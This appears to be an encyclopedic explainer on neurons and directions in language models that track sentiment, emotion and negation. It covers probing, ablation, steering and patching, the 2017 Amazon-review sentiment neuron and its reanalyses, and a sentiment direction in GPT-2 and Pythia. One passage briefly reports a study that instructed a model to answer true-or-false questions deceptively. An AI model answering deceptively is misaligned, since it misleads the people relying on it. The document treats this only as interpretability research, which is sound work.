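# Emotion-sensitive and logic-sensitive neurons in language models trained to predict the next token

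## What it means for a neuron to be sensitive to emotion or logic

A language model is a neural network that gives a probability to every possible next token in a text. A token is usually a word or part of a word, though some early models worked byte by byte. Developers train the network on a large corpus by next-token prediction, which means adjusting its internal weights so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. The corpus has no labels showing which sentences are sad or which contain a negation. Researchers have nonetheless found components in these models whose activity changes with the emotional tone of a text, or with words such as "not" and "because".

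A neuron is a component of the network whose activation is a single number. It is *sensitive* to a property of the text if its activation changes systematically with that property. This statistical relation doesn't imply that the model feels anything, and doesn't by itself show that the neuron affects what the model writes.

We will use the sentence *The soup was not good, so Anna left* as an example. It contains a negation ("not"), a connective ("so"), a positive word ("good") inside a negative judgement, and an emotion it does not name.

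### The training objective

For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and a model with weights $\theta$, next-token prediction minimises the cross-entropy loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The network gives each token $v$ a raw score $z_v$, called a logit, and converts the logits to probabilities with $p(v) = e^{z_v} / \sum_w e^{z_w}$. Suppose that after "The soup was not good, so Anna" the model gives "left" a probability of 0.1. That position adds $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.30$ to the sum. At a probability of 0.3, it would add 1.20.

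The formula contains only tokens and their probabilities. It has no term for emotion or logic, so a component that tracks Anna's displeasure can lower the loss only by improving predictions of words such as "left". However, a corpus can contain labels as ordinary text, such as the star rating in a review, and the model then has to predict those tokens like any others.

### States, streams and directions

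Older language models were often recurrent networks, which process a text one token at a time and carry a vector, the state, from each step to the next: $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$. When the network reaches "left", everything it retains about the soup is in that vector, so a researcher can follow one component of the state, or unit, through the text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes how researchers in the mid-2010s inspected such units by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets, line length and negation. The best-known emotion case, a sentiment neuron in a model of Amazon reviews, is also a unit of a recurrent network.

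Current models are mostly transformers. A transformer keeps a running vector at every token position, the residual stream, and each layer $\ell$ adds two things to it:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The attention part has several heads, which move information between positions. For example, a head can bring information about "not" to the position of "good". The MLP, or feed-forward part, then computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$ at each position separately. The entries of $\sigma(W_1 h + b_1)$ are the neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream, passes it through a nonlinear function $\sigma$ (one common choice turns negative values into zero), and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to the result.

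A direction is a weighted combination of components. For a direction $v$ of length one, $v^\top h$ measures how far an activation $h$ extends along it. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, give a reason to study neurons individually, which is that $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately and so makes each more likely to have its own meaning. No such operation singles out the components of the residual stream, so a property may lie along any direction there. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, though, and researchers still dispute whether neurons or directions are the better unit of description.

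Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to look for directions without choosing a property in advance. They train a separate network to approximate each activation as $h \approx Dz$, where $D$ holds a large set of learned directions and $z$ is nearly all zeros. Training minimises $\|h - Dz\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$, and the second term keeps few directions active at once. The researchers then look at the texts that activate a direction and name it, for example "complaints about food". The approximation loses information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on GPT-2 small, a base model (one trained only by next-token prediction). Replacing real activations with reconstructions cut performance by 10% when the autoencoder had been trained on task-specific data and by 40% when it had been trained on general text. A model may therefore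 have a direction for displeasure even if the autoencoder doesn't find one.

### Readable, selective, used

"The model has a negation neuron" can mean at least three different things, and evidence for one is often presented as evidence for another.

| Claim | In the soup sentence | Test | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The property is readable | A classifier can tell from the activations that the verdict is negative | Probe | The probe learns the task itself |
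| A unit is selective | One unit is active here and on other negative verdicts, and quiet elsewhere | Comparison across controlled texts | Choosing the best unit among thousands with no control set |
| The model uses it | Changing the unit changes the probability of "left" | Ablation, steering or patching | The intervention damages the model generally |

A probe is a small classifier, typically $\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$, that a researcher trains on a language model's activations $h$, using known labels for a property such as emotion or negation. The language model stays fixed, so only the probe learns from the labels. This is also the method's weakness, because a probe with enough capacity can memorise which words go with which label, and its accuracy may then depend little on how the model organises its activations.

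Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested how much probes memorise. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, so that "soup" might always count as a verb, and trained the same kinds of probe on these tags as on the real ones. A probe can only succeed on the random tags by memorising them. Their model was ELMo, a recurrent network trained to predict words in both directions, which makes it close to a pure next-token predictor but not quite one. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, while a probe with a hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%. They call the difference between these two scores a probe's selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the one with a hidden layer.

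*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises this check on the grounds that a control task in which "love" must always be a noun or always a verb doesn't resemble language, and that a pure memoriser is the best possible solution to it. That seems right, and it limits what the check can rule out. A selective probe has not simply memorised words, but it may still have picked up some correlate of the property. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) still subtracts control scores in this way when probing Pythia, a family of base models, for twelve linguistic concepts.

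The choice of texts can introduce correlates of the feature being probed. Gurnee and colleagues, who also studied Pythia models, give the example of a probe for politicians. If every contrasting example is non-political, the probe can't distinguish "politician" from "political". Similarly, if all of a sentiment probe's negative examples contain "not" or "bad", it can't distinguish negative sentiment from the presence of those words.

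Saying that a unit is selective is a narrower claim, because it concerns one neuron or direction, which must be active when the property is present and inactive when it is absent. Gurnee and colleagues measure this by precision (the share of cases where the neuron fires that have the property) and recall (the share of cases with the property where the neuron fires). If the property is "negative verdict", high recall with low precision suggests that the neuron tracks something broader, or several things at once, while high precision with low recall suggests that it tracks something narrower, such as bad food.

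The usual error is to mistake chance results for sensitivity. A layer can hold thousands of neurons, and if a researcher tests 5,000 irrelevant ones at the 5% level, about 250 will pass by luck. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) describes an early analysis of 5,120 neurons in the model Qwen 3.5 27B. The best 50 predicted one measure of task difficulty with an error of 0.79, against 1.98 for the whole layer, but the researchers had not documented that they chose the 50 without using the test data. When they repeated the selection within each training portion of the data, the whole layer predicted better than the selected neurons. This selection problem doesn't depend on how Qwen was trained.

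Testing the chosen neurons on fresh data is not enough, because the information may be spread so widely that almost any set of neurons would work as well. *NeuroActiSep* (2026), a study that uses neurons to detect factual errors, compared its chosen neurons with 250 random sets that had the same number of neurons from each layer. The chosen sets beat the random average in every model on trivia questions, but never did in another comparison on Qwen. The ranking method can also mislead. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) point out that researchers commonly use the same probe to rank neurons and to judge the ranking, which confuses the quality of the probe with the quality of the ranking.

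Showing that a model uses a neuron or direction requires an intervention. In an ablation, the researcher sets a neuron's activation to zero or to its average value, or removes the part of an activation that lies along a direction $v$, giving $\tilde{h} = h - (v^\top h)\,v$. In steering, the researcher adds a direction, $\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is often the difference between average activations on two kinds of text. Activation patching copies activations from one input into another. For example, one could run the model on "The soup was good, so Anna", copy some activations into the run on the negated version, and check whether "stayed" becomes more likely relative to "left". If it does, the copied activations carry information that affects the choice between the two words. Patching does not show what the two inputs have in common, as Sharkey and colleagues note.

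How far readable and used can come apart is clear from Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*. They fitted linear probes for people's birth years on Llama-2-7B, a base model, and then swapped the activation along each probe's direction between, say, a person born in the 1920s and one born in the 1980s. If the model used that direction, its predicted decade should have moved. An ordinary least-squares probe fitted the years best, with an error of 0.067, yet swapping along its direction left the prediction as far from the target (13.7) as doing nothing. A probe with a penalty on large weights fitted worse, at 0.251, and roughly halved the distance, to 7.1. The explanation is in the weight that the probe gives each principal direction of the activations:

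$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

Here $\mathrm{cov}$ is the direction's covariance with the birth year, $\sigma^2$ its variance, $n$ the number of examples and $\lambda$ the penalty. With $\lambda = 0$, a direction that barely varies gets a very large weight if it correlates even slightly with the birth year, whether or not the model uses it.

Interventions can also mislead, because they can push a network into states it never reached in training, where almost any behaviour may get worse. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that removing a chosen group of attention heads from a Pythia model lowered accuracy on one task by 38 percentage points. Removing random heads from the same layers lowered it by 21 points on average over ten draws, and by 73 in the worst draw, so the 38-point drop is not decisive evidence that the task depends on the chosen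 heads in particular.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a better-controlled design in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a post-trained model, to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. Ablating sparse-autoencoder features that mattered both to a truth probe and to the model's output flipped 13 to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features. Every output was still a valid "True" or "False", so general breakdown can't explain the flips. Steering experiments need similar controls, including for steering strength. In *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026), the steering direction worked where a matched random direction mostly failed, but stronger steering could reduce the model's general capability.

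A null result is also hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues observe that behaviour may persist after an ablation because the same information exists elsewhere in the network.

### Words and what they add up to

Even a unit that passes all these tests may be doing something simpler than its name suggests. For example, a unit that fires on "not" detects a word, which is different from computing what "not good" means. Suppose that a sentiment unit simply adds +1 for "good", −1 for "bad" and a fixed amount $n$ for "not". Then "not good" scores $1 + n$ and "not bad" scores $-1 + n$, so "not good" always scores 2 higher, even though readers find "not bad" more positive. To get the order right, the model has to make the effect of "good" depend on whether "not" is present.

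An experiment that compares only "good" with "not good" would miss this, since $n = -2$ fits that pair perfectly. The test has to include all four phrases, preferably with adjectives that were not in the probe's training data, because a model could have stored "not bad" as a set phrase. The probe should also be linear. A more flexible probe could itself combine separate representations of "not" and "good", and the experimenter would wrongly attribute that computation to the model.

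A similar distinction applies to emotion. A unit that responds only to words such as "annoyed" or "furious" would not respond to the soup sentence, where the reader infers annoyance or disappointment from the fact that Anna left. To show that a model makes this inference, a researcher needs to compare texts that imply an emotion without naming it with similarly worded texts that have a different implication, such as "The soup was not hot, so Anna waited." The researcher also needs texts about other unpleasant emotions, such as fear or grief, because a unit that tracks only sentiment, the positive or negative tone of a text, would otherwise look like an annoyance unit.

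### Base models and assistants

The claim concerns next-token prediction, but most familiar chatbots have had further training. Post-training turns a base model into an assistant, usually with example conversations and reinforcement learning from people's ratings of its answers. Both can encourage attention to a user's mood or to the exact scope of an instruction. An emotion-sensitive unit in an assistant may therefore have formed during next-token prediction, or post-training may have created or changed it.

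*Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) looked in Llama 3 for units selective for personality traits and found many for agreeableness in the earliest layers. It describes this as consistent with instruction tuning, a form of post-training that rewards cooperative replies. That explanation may be right, but the pattern in one model can't show whether instruction tuning produced those units or training on ordinary text already had.

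Researchers can separate the effects of next-token prediction from those of later training by running the same test on the base model and on the assistant made from it. A positive result in the base model is direct evidence about what next-token prediction can produce, while a positive result in the assistant shows only what the two stages of training produced together. The comparison takes some care, because further training can rotate the direction that represents a property, and Barez and colleagues warn that current methods may then mistake an old feature for a new one.

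## The sentiment neuron in a model of Amazon reviews

The idea that a language model can contain an emotion-sensitive neuron comes largely from Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever's *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017). They trained a recurrent network to predict the next byte of Amazon product reviews and found a unit whose value separated positive reviews from negative ones. *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?* (2026) credits this work with the concept of neurons that respond to specific emotions, but Radford and colleagues tested the unit only on positive versus negative tone.

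The network had no post-training, so it is a pure next-token predictor whose tokens are bytes.

### A network that predicts bytes

In English text a byte is usually one character, so *The soup was not good, so Anna left* takes 35 predictions, including four for the word "left". Radford and colleagues thought it was unclear in advance whether such a low-level task could produce high-level representations.

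Their network has a single layer of 4,096 units, arranged as a multiplicative LSTM. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a recurrent network that updates its state, called the cell state $c_t$, by

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot u_t$$

where $\odot$ multiplies component by component. The network computes $f_t$, $i_t$ and $u_t$ from the current byte and the previous state. For each unit, $f_t$ sets how much of the old value stays, and $i_t$ sets how much of the new value $u_t$ enters. A unit with $f_t$ near 1 and $i_t$ near 0 keeps its value over many bytes, so it could carry a verdict on the soup through to the end of the sentence. In the multiplicative version, the current byte also rescales the previous state before the network computes these quantities. Radford and colleagues preferred it because it learned faster than an ordinary LSTM.

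The training corpus held 82 million reviews written between 1996 and 2014, or about 38 billion bytes. One pass through it took a month on four graphics processors. The finished network reached 1.12 bits per byte, so the probability it gave the correct next byte had a geometric mean of about $2^{-1.12} \approx 0.46$. Wolfram's *Sentiment Language Model Trained on Amazon Product Review Data*, a catalogue entry for the released network, lists 86,245,112 parameters.

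### How one unit stood out

Radford and colleagues did not look through the units one by one. They ran labelled texts through the finished network, took the 4,096 cell values after the last byte, squashed each into the range from −1 to 1, and trained a logistic regression classifier to predict the label from them. This is a linear probe with an L1 penalty on the weights. For texts $x_i$ with labels $y_i = \pm 1$, the classifier minimises

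$$\sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w^\top x_i + b)}\right) + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

The second term penalizes every nonzero weight, so units that add little end up with a weight of exactly zero. *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), OpenAI's blog post announcing the result, reports that the classifier used surprisingly few units and that a single one was highly predictive of sentiment.

Radford and colleagues tested this unit on reviews from the film site IMDB. A threshold on the unit alone classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. An established method based on word sequences scored 91.87%. A histogram of the unit's final values had two clearly separated peaks, one for negative reviews and one for positive reviews. They concluded that almost all the sentiment information the model retains is in this one unit.

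The choice of this unit from among thousands was probably not luck. In *Sentiment Neuron*, Chada (2017) tested the released network on nearly 600,000 Yelp reviews of businesses, calling a review positive whenever the unit's value was above zero. This rule, which needs no fitted threshold, classified 93.67% of the reviews correctly, compared with 94.86% for a classifier that used all the units. Describing the result as needing no labels is slightly misleading, though, because finding which of the 4,096 units to read required labelled reviews.

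The unit's value changes as the network processes a text. In OpenAI's example, a film review with the phrase "got lost in the film", the value dropped after "lost" and again at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" is not negative in itself. Chada saw similar jumps at full stops, and a move in the negative direction at "not a good". The unit also responded to the literal meaning of a sarcastic opening and registered praise for a rival restaurant as positive. These are single examples, and none of them tests whether the unit combines "not" with the adjective or just adds up the effects of separate words.

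### The choice of corpus

The training objective contained no sentiment labels, and Radford and colleagues wrote in OpenAI's post that they were very surprised to find an interpretable unit. But they wanted good sentiment representations, and picked a very large corpus that resembled the task they planned to test. People often cite the result as something that nobody designed in, which is less true of the data than of the objective. Earlier researchers had trained sentence encoders on novels and got weak results on consumer reviews, and Radford and colleagues suspected that the mismatch between the two kinds of text was partly to blame. In *Practical Text Classification With Large Pre-Trained Language Models*, Kant, Puri and colleagues (2018) likewise preferred Amazon reviews to a corpus of books because reviews are "rich in emotional context".

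The network generally compared better with other systems on text that resembled its training corpus. On short film reviews it scored 86.9%, against 83.1% for the best earlier method, and on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of sentences from film reviews, it scored 91.8%, against 90.2%. With only 11 labelled sentences it matched an older system that had used 6,920. It lost this advantage on text other than reviews, scoring 88.5% on a test of opinion polarity in phrases, where the best supervised system scored 93.3%. It did badly at judging how closely related two image captions were, with a correlation of 0.79 with human ratings, against 0.87 for the best system. Even on Yelp reviews it scored 95.22%, slightly below the 95.64% of a simple classifier that counts short word sequences. Radford and colleagues point out that Yelp reviewers write about hospitality and atmosphere, which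 product reviews seldom mention. All of these scores come from classifiers that used the full set of units, so they don't measure the sentiment unit alone.

OpenAI nevertheless suggested that the phenomenon was a general property of certain large networks that predict the next step of their input. Two attempts to repeat it on other material give that suggestion little support. Ferreira and Whitehead (2019), in *Learning to Generate Music With Sentiment*, trained the same kind of network, also with 4,096 units, to predict the next symbol in piano arrangements of video game music. A classifier on its units could tell positive from negative phrases with 89.83% accuracy, but the L1 penalty left 161 units with nonzero weights, and no single unit dominated. Either the kind of material or the small amount of it could explain the lack of a dominant unit, since the training data consisted of altered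 copies of just 728 pieces.

*Finding Semantic Units in Deep Language Models* (Denk, 2018) shows that the amount of training text matters. Denk's networks developed no sentiment unit after training on 0.2 million Amazon reviews, but did after 20 million. A corpus of 57,650 song lyrics yielded no unit for happy or sad mood, but this result is hard to interpret because the corpus was smaller than the review sample that also failed. Yet 23,220 emails were enough to produce a unit that tracked spam. In one implementation this unit scored 87%, against 91% for all units together, though its results in the main experiments were lopsided, so it detected spam less well than that figure suggests. The amount of text a network needs seems to depend on the property, and perhaps on how strongly the property affects the wording.

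Even with a suitable corpus, the network also has to learn to predict the text well. In *Large Scale Language Modeling*, Puri, Kirby and colleagues (2018) retrained the 4,096-unit network on the same Amazon reviews with many different training settings. A run that reached 1.117 bits per character produced a classifier with 90.2% accuracy on SST. Another run, whose learning rate was too high, stalled at 1.476 bits per character, and its classifier reached 65.4%. These classifiers again used all the units, and Puri and colleagues do not report the accuracy of a single unit.

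### Deleting the unit from the classifier

The other 4,095 units may also carry substantial information about sentiment, even though this unit alone does nearly as well on IMDB as the full network. If several units carry the same signal, any one of them may do nearly as well alone as all of them do together. The L1 penalty also tends to hide such duplicates. When two units carry the same information, the classifier incurs a smaller penalty by putting its weight on the one that varies more and setting the other's weight to zero.

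Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested this directly. They used the released network and trained new classifiers with all the units, with the sentiment unit deleted, and with that unit alone. They did this on SST, short film reviews (MR), customer reviews (CR) and IMDB, with these accuracies:

| Inputs to the classifier | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
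| All 4,096 units | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| Sentiment unit deleted | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Sentiment unit alone | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

The IMDB figures differ a little from the 2017 ones because Donnelly and Roegiest split the data differently. Deleting the unit never lowered accuracy by more than 0.66 points. On SST, deleting it raised accuracy by 0.11 points. They tested on a fifth of the data, so if they used all 9,613 sentences of the two-class treebank, the gain is about two sentences. That is too few to support their claim that the unit appears to hinder performance there. The most helpful single deletion, of a different unit, raised accuracy only to 92.15%, which suggests that such small gains are mostly noise.

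Donnelly and Roegiest then drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units and trained a classifier on each set. Most of these classifiers beat the sentiment unit, whose score of 88.52% fell in the lower tail of their distribution. A random set of 100 has about a 2.4% chance of containing the sentiment unit, so its presence can't explain the result. The comparison favours the sets, because each set's classifier has 100 weights to fit and the single unit's has one. Many units were also poor predictors on their own. The sentiment unit is therefore still unusual, although Donnelly and Roegiest found others that came close to it.

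Radford and colleagues' conclusion can mean two things. If it means that one unit is enough to recover nearly all the available sentiment information, it is roughly right for long reviews, where the unit trails the full set by 0.82 points. It is less accurate for single sentences, since the unit's error rate on SST is 11.48%, about 40% higher than the full set's 8.24%. If it means that the information is only in this unit, it is wrong, because the second row of the table shows that the rest of the network holds nearly everything a classifier needs. Later researchers have often looked for sentiment along a direction rather than in one unit, as in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), which studied GPT-2.

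Such a unit does seem to reappear when researchers retrain the network. Donnelly and Roegiest trained their own copy on Amazon reviews and found one strongly predictive unit with the opposite polarity, so that high values meant negative sentiment. They report that NVIDIA's copy also had reversed polarity. The sign doesn't matter, because negating a unit and all its connections leaves the network's predictions unchanged. Donnelly and Roegiest call the unit an artefact of the network architecture, but the architecture can't be the whole explanation, because the music model had the same architecture and no dominant unit.

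In their last experiment, on how the network represents a whole text, Donnelly and Roegiest added "Wonderful" or "Terrible" to the end of each test example and reran the classifier that uses all 4,096 final values. On SST, accuracy fell from 91.76% to 52.17% with "Wonderful" and to 72.16% with "Terrible". One added word hardly affected accuracy on IMDB, where reviews are about ten times longer, but ten added words lowered it to 50.30% and 53.17%. These results are close to chance, since IMDB has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. When they instead averaged each unit's value over the whole text, accuracy on SST stayed at about 89% with either word.

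So the final state mostly reflects the latest words. A classifier that uses the final state after "The soup was not good, so Anna left. Wonderful" could easily label the review positive. The final state is thus a poor summary of a review, but it suits a network trained only to predict what comes next. Donnelly and Roegiest did not run this test on the sentiment unit alone, so we don't know how much one word would change that unit's value. Radford and colleagues described the unit as tracking the *local* sentiment of a review as the network processes it, which suggests that its value would change too.

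### Fixing the unit while the network writes

The language model ran unchanged in all of these tests. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit from the classifier's input after the network had processed the text with the unit in place. Their experiment shows that a classifier can classify sentiment without the unit, but it doesn't test whether the network uses the unit to predict text. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, blur this distinction when they cite the experiment as showing a minimal effect on "the network's ability to detect and label sentiment".

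The only direct evidence on that question in the 2017 work comes from generated text. Radford and colleagues fixed the unit at +1 or −1 at every step while the network generated reviews. One sample generated at +1 began "Best hammock ever!", and one generated at −1 complained of "A waste of time and money." The control was incomplete, since another negative sample opened with "Great little item" before describing how hard it was to attach to a crib. Radford and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the corpus, which has more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

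They published ten samples but did not report a success rate or compare the unit with others. Chada fixed a different unit, number 801, at −1 and the model wrote "This is the greatest movie ever!", which may mean that other units can also set the tone of the text. The praise could just as well have nothing to do with unit 801, since a network trained on Amazon reviews writes a lot of praise anyway.

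Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019) measured the effect in *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*. They gave a network of the same design 1,000 real reviews as prompts, had it write 20 new reviews for each, and used a separate classifier to check whether each new review had the same sentiment as its prompt. For Amazon reviews, the sentiment matched in 63.2% of cases when the network ran normally and 70.7% when they held the sentiment unit at a fixed value. For Yelp reviews, it matched in 71.0% and 70.1% of cases, a difference within the margin of error. With a modest effect on one dataset and none on the other, the "direct dial" for sentiment that OpenAI's post describes was rather unreliable here. Some of the weakness may come from the network's tendency to drift off topic, as when it wrote about a restaurant after a prompt about a shirt.

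The 2019 reanalysis never altered the running network, so it doesn't contradict the effect on generation. But the generation experiments don't show that the network normally depends on this unit. When the unit is held at a fixed value, that value feeds into every other unit at the next step, and each byte the network writes comes back as input. Once the first few words are positive, all the units are responding to positive text, including any that carry sentiment independently.

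A more direct test would ablate the unit while the network reads new reviews, and compare the damage to its predictions with the damage from ablating other units. The duplicate information that Donnelly and Roegiest found could still hide the unit's role. Leavitt and Morcos argue that even a clear result would apply only to a network that had learned with the unit available. To test whether a model of reviews needs such a unit at all, researchers would have to discourage selective units during training and check whether the model still predicts as well. Leavitt and Morcos did this in other networks by adding a training penalty, and found that selectivity in individual units was largely unnecessary.

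## A sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia

The network with the sentiment neuron had one layer and was trained only on product reviews. In 2023, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* looked for sentiment in transformers trained on general text, as a direction in the residual stream instead of a single unit. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024) revised the work in *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, adding longer reviews and more models. Most of the experiments use the 12-layer GPT-2 small and versions of Pythia with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. These are all base models, so any sentiment direction in them came from next-token prediction.

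### Five methods and 55 adjectives

Tigges and colleagues generated short film reviews from a template, such as "I thought this movie was perfect, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". The adjective and verb were both positive or both negative. A model that follows the tone continues a positive review with a word like "great" and a negative one with a word like "terrible". They used 55 adjectives to find directions and kept 30 for testing.

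The simplest method compares averages. Let $P$ be the positive prompts, $N$ the negative ones, and $a_x^L$ the residual stream at layer $L$ at the adjective in prompt $x$. The mean-difference direction is

$$v^L = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} a_x^L - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} a_x^L$$

Two other methods do not use the labels. K-means sorts the vectors into two clusters and takes the line between their centres. Principal component analysis (PCA) takes the direction along which the vectors vary most. A fourth method uses the weights of a logistic regression probe.

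The fifth, distributed alignment search (DAS), swaps the part of the activation along a candidate direction between positive and negative prompts. It then uses gradient descent to adjust the direction so that the swap changes the predicted word as much as possible.

The five methods found similar directions in the first layer of GPT-2 small. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The mean-difference direction had a similarity of 0.991 with the direction from logistic regression, 0.946 with PCA and 0.869 with DAS. The lowest similarity for any pair was 0.726, between DAS and k-means. A random direction had a similarity of at most 0.024 with any of the five. Tigges and colleagues concluded that the methods all approximate one direction.

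That conclusion is a little too strong. The cosine of 0.991 is less informative than it looks, because a logistic regression that starts from zero weights takes its first step along the difference of means when the classes are equally large. A cosine of 0.726 is an angle of about 43°. Agreement was weaker in two other base models, where the cosine was 0.458 between k-means and logistic regression in Gemma 2B and 0.295 between k-means and DAS in StableLM 3B. These values are far above chance, but a cosine of 0.295 is an angle of 73°, so it is hard to call the two directions the same.

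The directions carried over to other words. In GPT-2 small, the k-means clusters from adjectives correctly classified all the test verbs at every layer from 1 to 11. Their accuracy was lower on adverbs in a sentence about a traveller, at 50% in the embedding layer and at most 84.2%, at layer 6. In ordinary web text, the direction agreed with GPT-4's sentiment labels for 78 to 89% of the tokens at its two extremes, depending on the method.

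### Swapping and removing the direction

To test whether a model uses the direction, Tigges and colleagues patched it. For a direction $v$ of length one, an activation $h$, and the matching activation $h'$ from a text of opposite sentiment, the patched activation is

$$\tilde{h} = h - (v^\top h)\,v + (v^\top h')\,v$$

The patch leaves everything perpendicular to $v$ unchanged. A prediction "flips" if the model gave the positive answer a higher probability than the negative one before the patch and a lower probability after it, or the reverse.

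They ran this test on Pythia 1.4B, first with template reviews that used new adjectives, then with phrases from the film reviews in SST. For SST they asked the model to complete "Review Sentiment:" with "Positive" or "Negative", dropped the 17% of phrases that it got wrong, and matched the rest into 460 pairs with equal numbers of tokens. These are the shares of predictions that flipped, at the best layer for each method:

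| Direction | Template reviews | SST phrases |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100.0% | 53.5% |
| Mean difference | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| K-means | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| PCA | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random | 0.0% | 0.6% |

DAS, the only method that optimises for this effect, found the direction that flipped 53.5% of the SST predictions. That is a striking result for a direction that came from a few dozen adjectives. The other four directions flipped between 12 and 17%, well above the random direction, but they gave much weaker control than the DAS direction.

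The patches had the largest effect on SST near the middle of the network. If the direction were just a property of the word embeddings, the effect would probably be largest in the first or last layer.

Tigges and colleagues ran the ablation experiments on Pythia 2.8B, using SST sentences that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the variation along the DAS direction at every token and layer lowered accuracy to 62%. Random guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. Ablating random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%. On 2,000 longer IMDB reviews, also all correctly classified beforehand, ablating the DAS direction lowered accuracy to 57%.

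### Commas, full stops and the second "movie"

The model has to get sentiment from "perfect" and "enjoyed" to the final "is", where it predicts the next word. Tigges and colleagues traced this in GPT-2 small by patching the output of one attention head at a time, and found nine heads that matter. Writing 7.1 for head 1 of layer 7, they work as follows:

1. Heads 6.4, 7.1 and 7.5 copy sentiment from the adjective and the verb to the second "movie", in "This movie is".
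2. Heads 8.5 and 9.10 read it at "movie" and write it to "is".
3. Heads 10.1, 10.4 and 11.9 read the adjective and verb directly and also write to "is".
4. Head 9.2 reads from both places.

The vector at the second "movie" comes to hold a summary of the opinion, even though the word itself doesn't describe the film's quality. Tigges and colleagues call this the summarization motif. It is a minor route in this short prompt, since patching what heads 7.1 and 7.5 send through the later readers shifted the difference between positive and negative logits by only 7% and 4%.

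They also tested how much the circuit depends on the sentiment direction. Patching the whole circuit at the adjective and verb flipped 97% of predictions, while patching it only along the direction flipped 58.3%. The direction therefore carries much, but not all, of the information these heads use.

Summaries matter more when a text describes several people. In a second template, one character loves parties, another hates them, both are invited to a gala, and the model has to predict whether one of them feels "excited" or "nervous". Pythia 2.8B was the smallest model that could do this. Several of its heads attended mainly to the comma after the relevant phrase, as in "Jack loves parties,". In the soup sentence, the corresponding place to store the opinion of the soup would be the comma after "good". The sentiment neuron's value also jumped at full stops, so the pattern may not be specific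 to transformers.

Tigges and colleagues measured the effect by patching in values from a story with the opposite preferences. They held the attention patterns fixed so that the model could not stop attending to the altered commas. Patching only the words before the punctuation lowered the logit difference by 38%, patching only the commas and full stops lowered it by 37%, and patching everything lowered it by 75%, almost exactly the sum of the two.

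The punctuation had the larger effect in five of the seven models tested this way. The gap was negligible in Qwen 1.8B (72% against 71%) and very large in Mistral 7B (100% against 16%). The relative effect of the full stops also grew with distance, from 0.29 times that of the words before them when no extra text followed each preference to 1.15 times when 22 irrelevant tokens did.

The same thing happens in real reviews. Ablating the sentiment direction only at commas lowered Pythia 2.8B's accuracy on SST from 100% to 82%. The model lost 36% of its above-chance accuracy, nearly half of the 76% it lost when the direction was ablated at every token. Replacing the entire activation at each comma with an average comma activation lowered accuracy by a similar amount, 19 points, so the sentiment direction seems to hold most of the information at commas that the model needs for this task.

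It is less clear how general the role of punctuation is. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) zeroed out tokens while models answered questions. In layers 7 to 11 of GPT-2, full stops and question marks were enough for good performance even when almost all other tokens were zeroed out, and zeroing out this punctuation made performance collapse. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in only the first layer of DeepSeek and in no layer of Gemma.

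### "You never fail"

Tigges and colleagues followed the sentiment value of single words through the layers of GPT-2 small in the text "You never fail. Don't doubt it. I don't like you." At first "fail" and "doubt" were negative and "like" was positive. After several layers all three had changed sign, which would not happen if the direction registered only positive and negative words.

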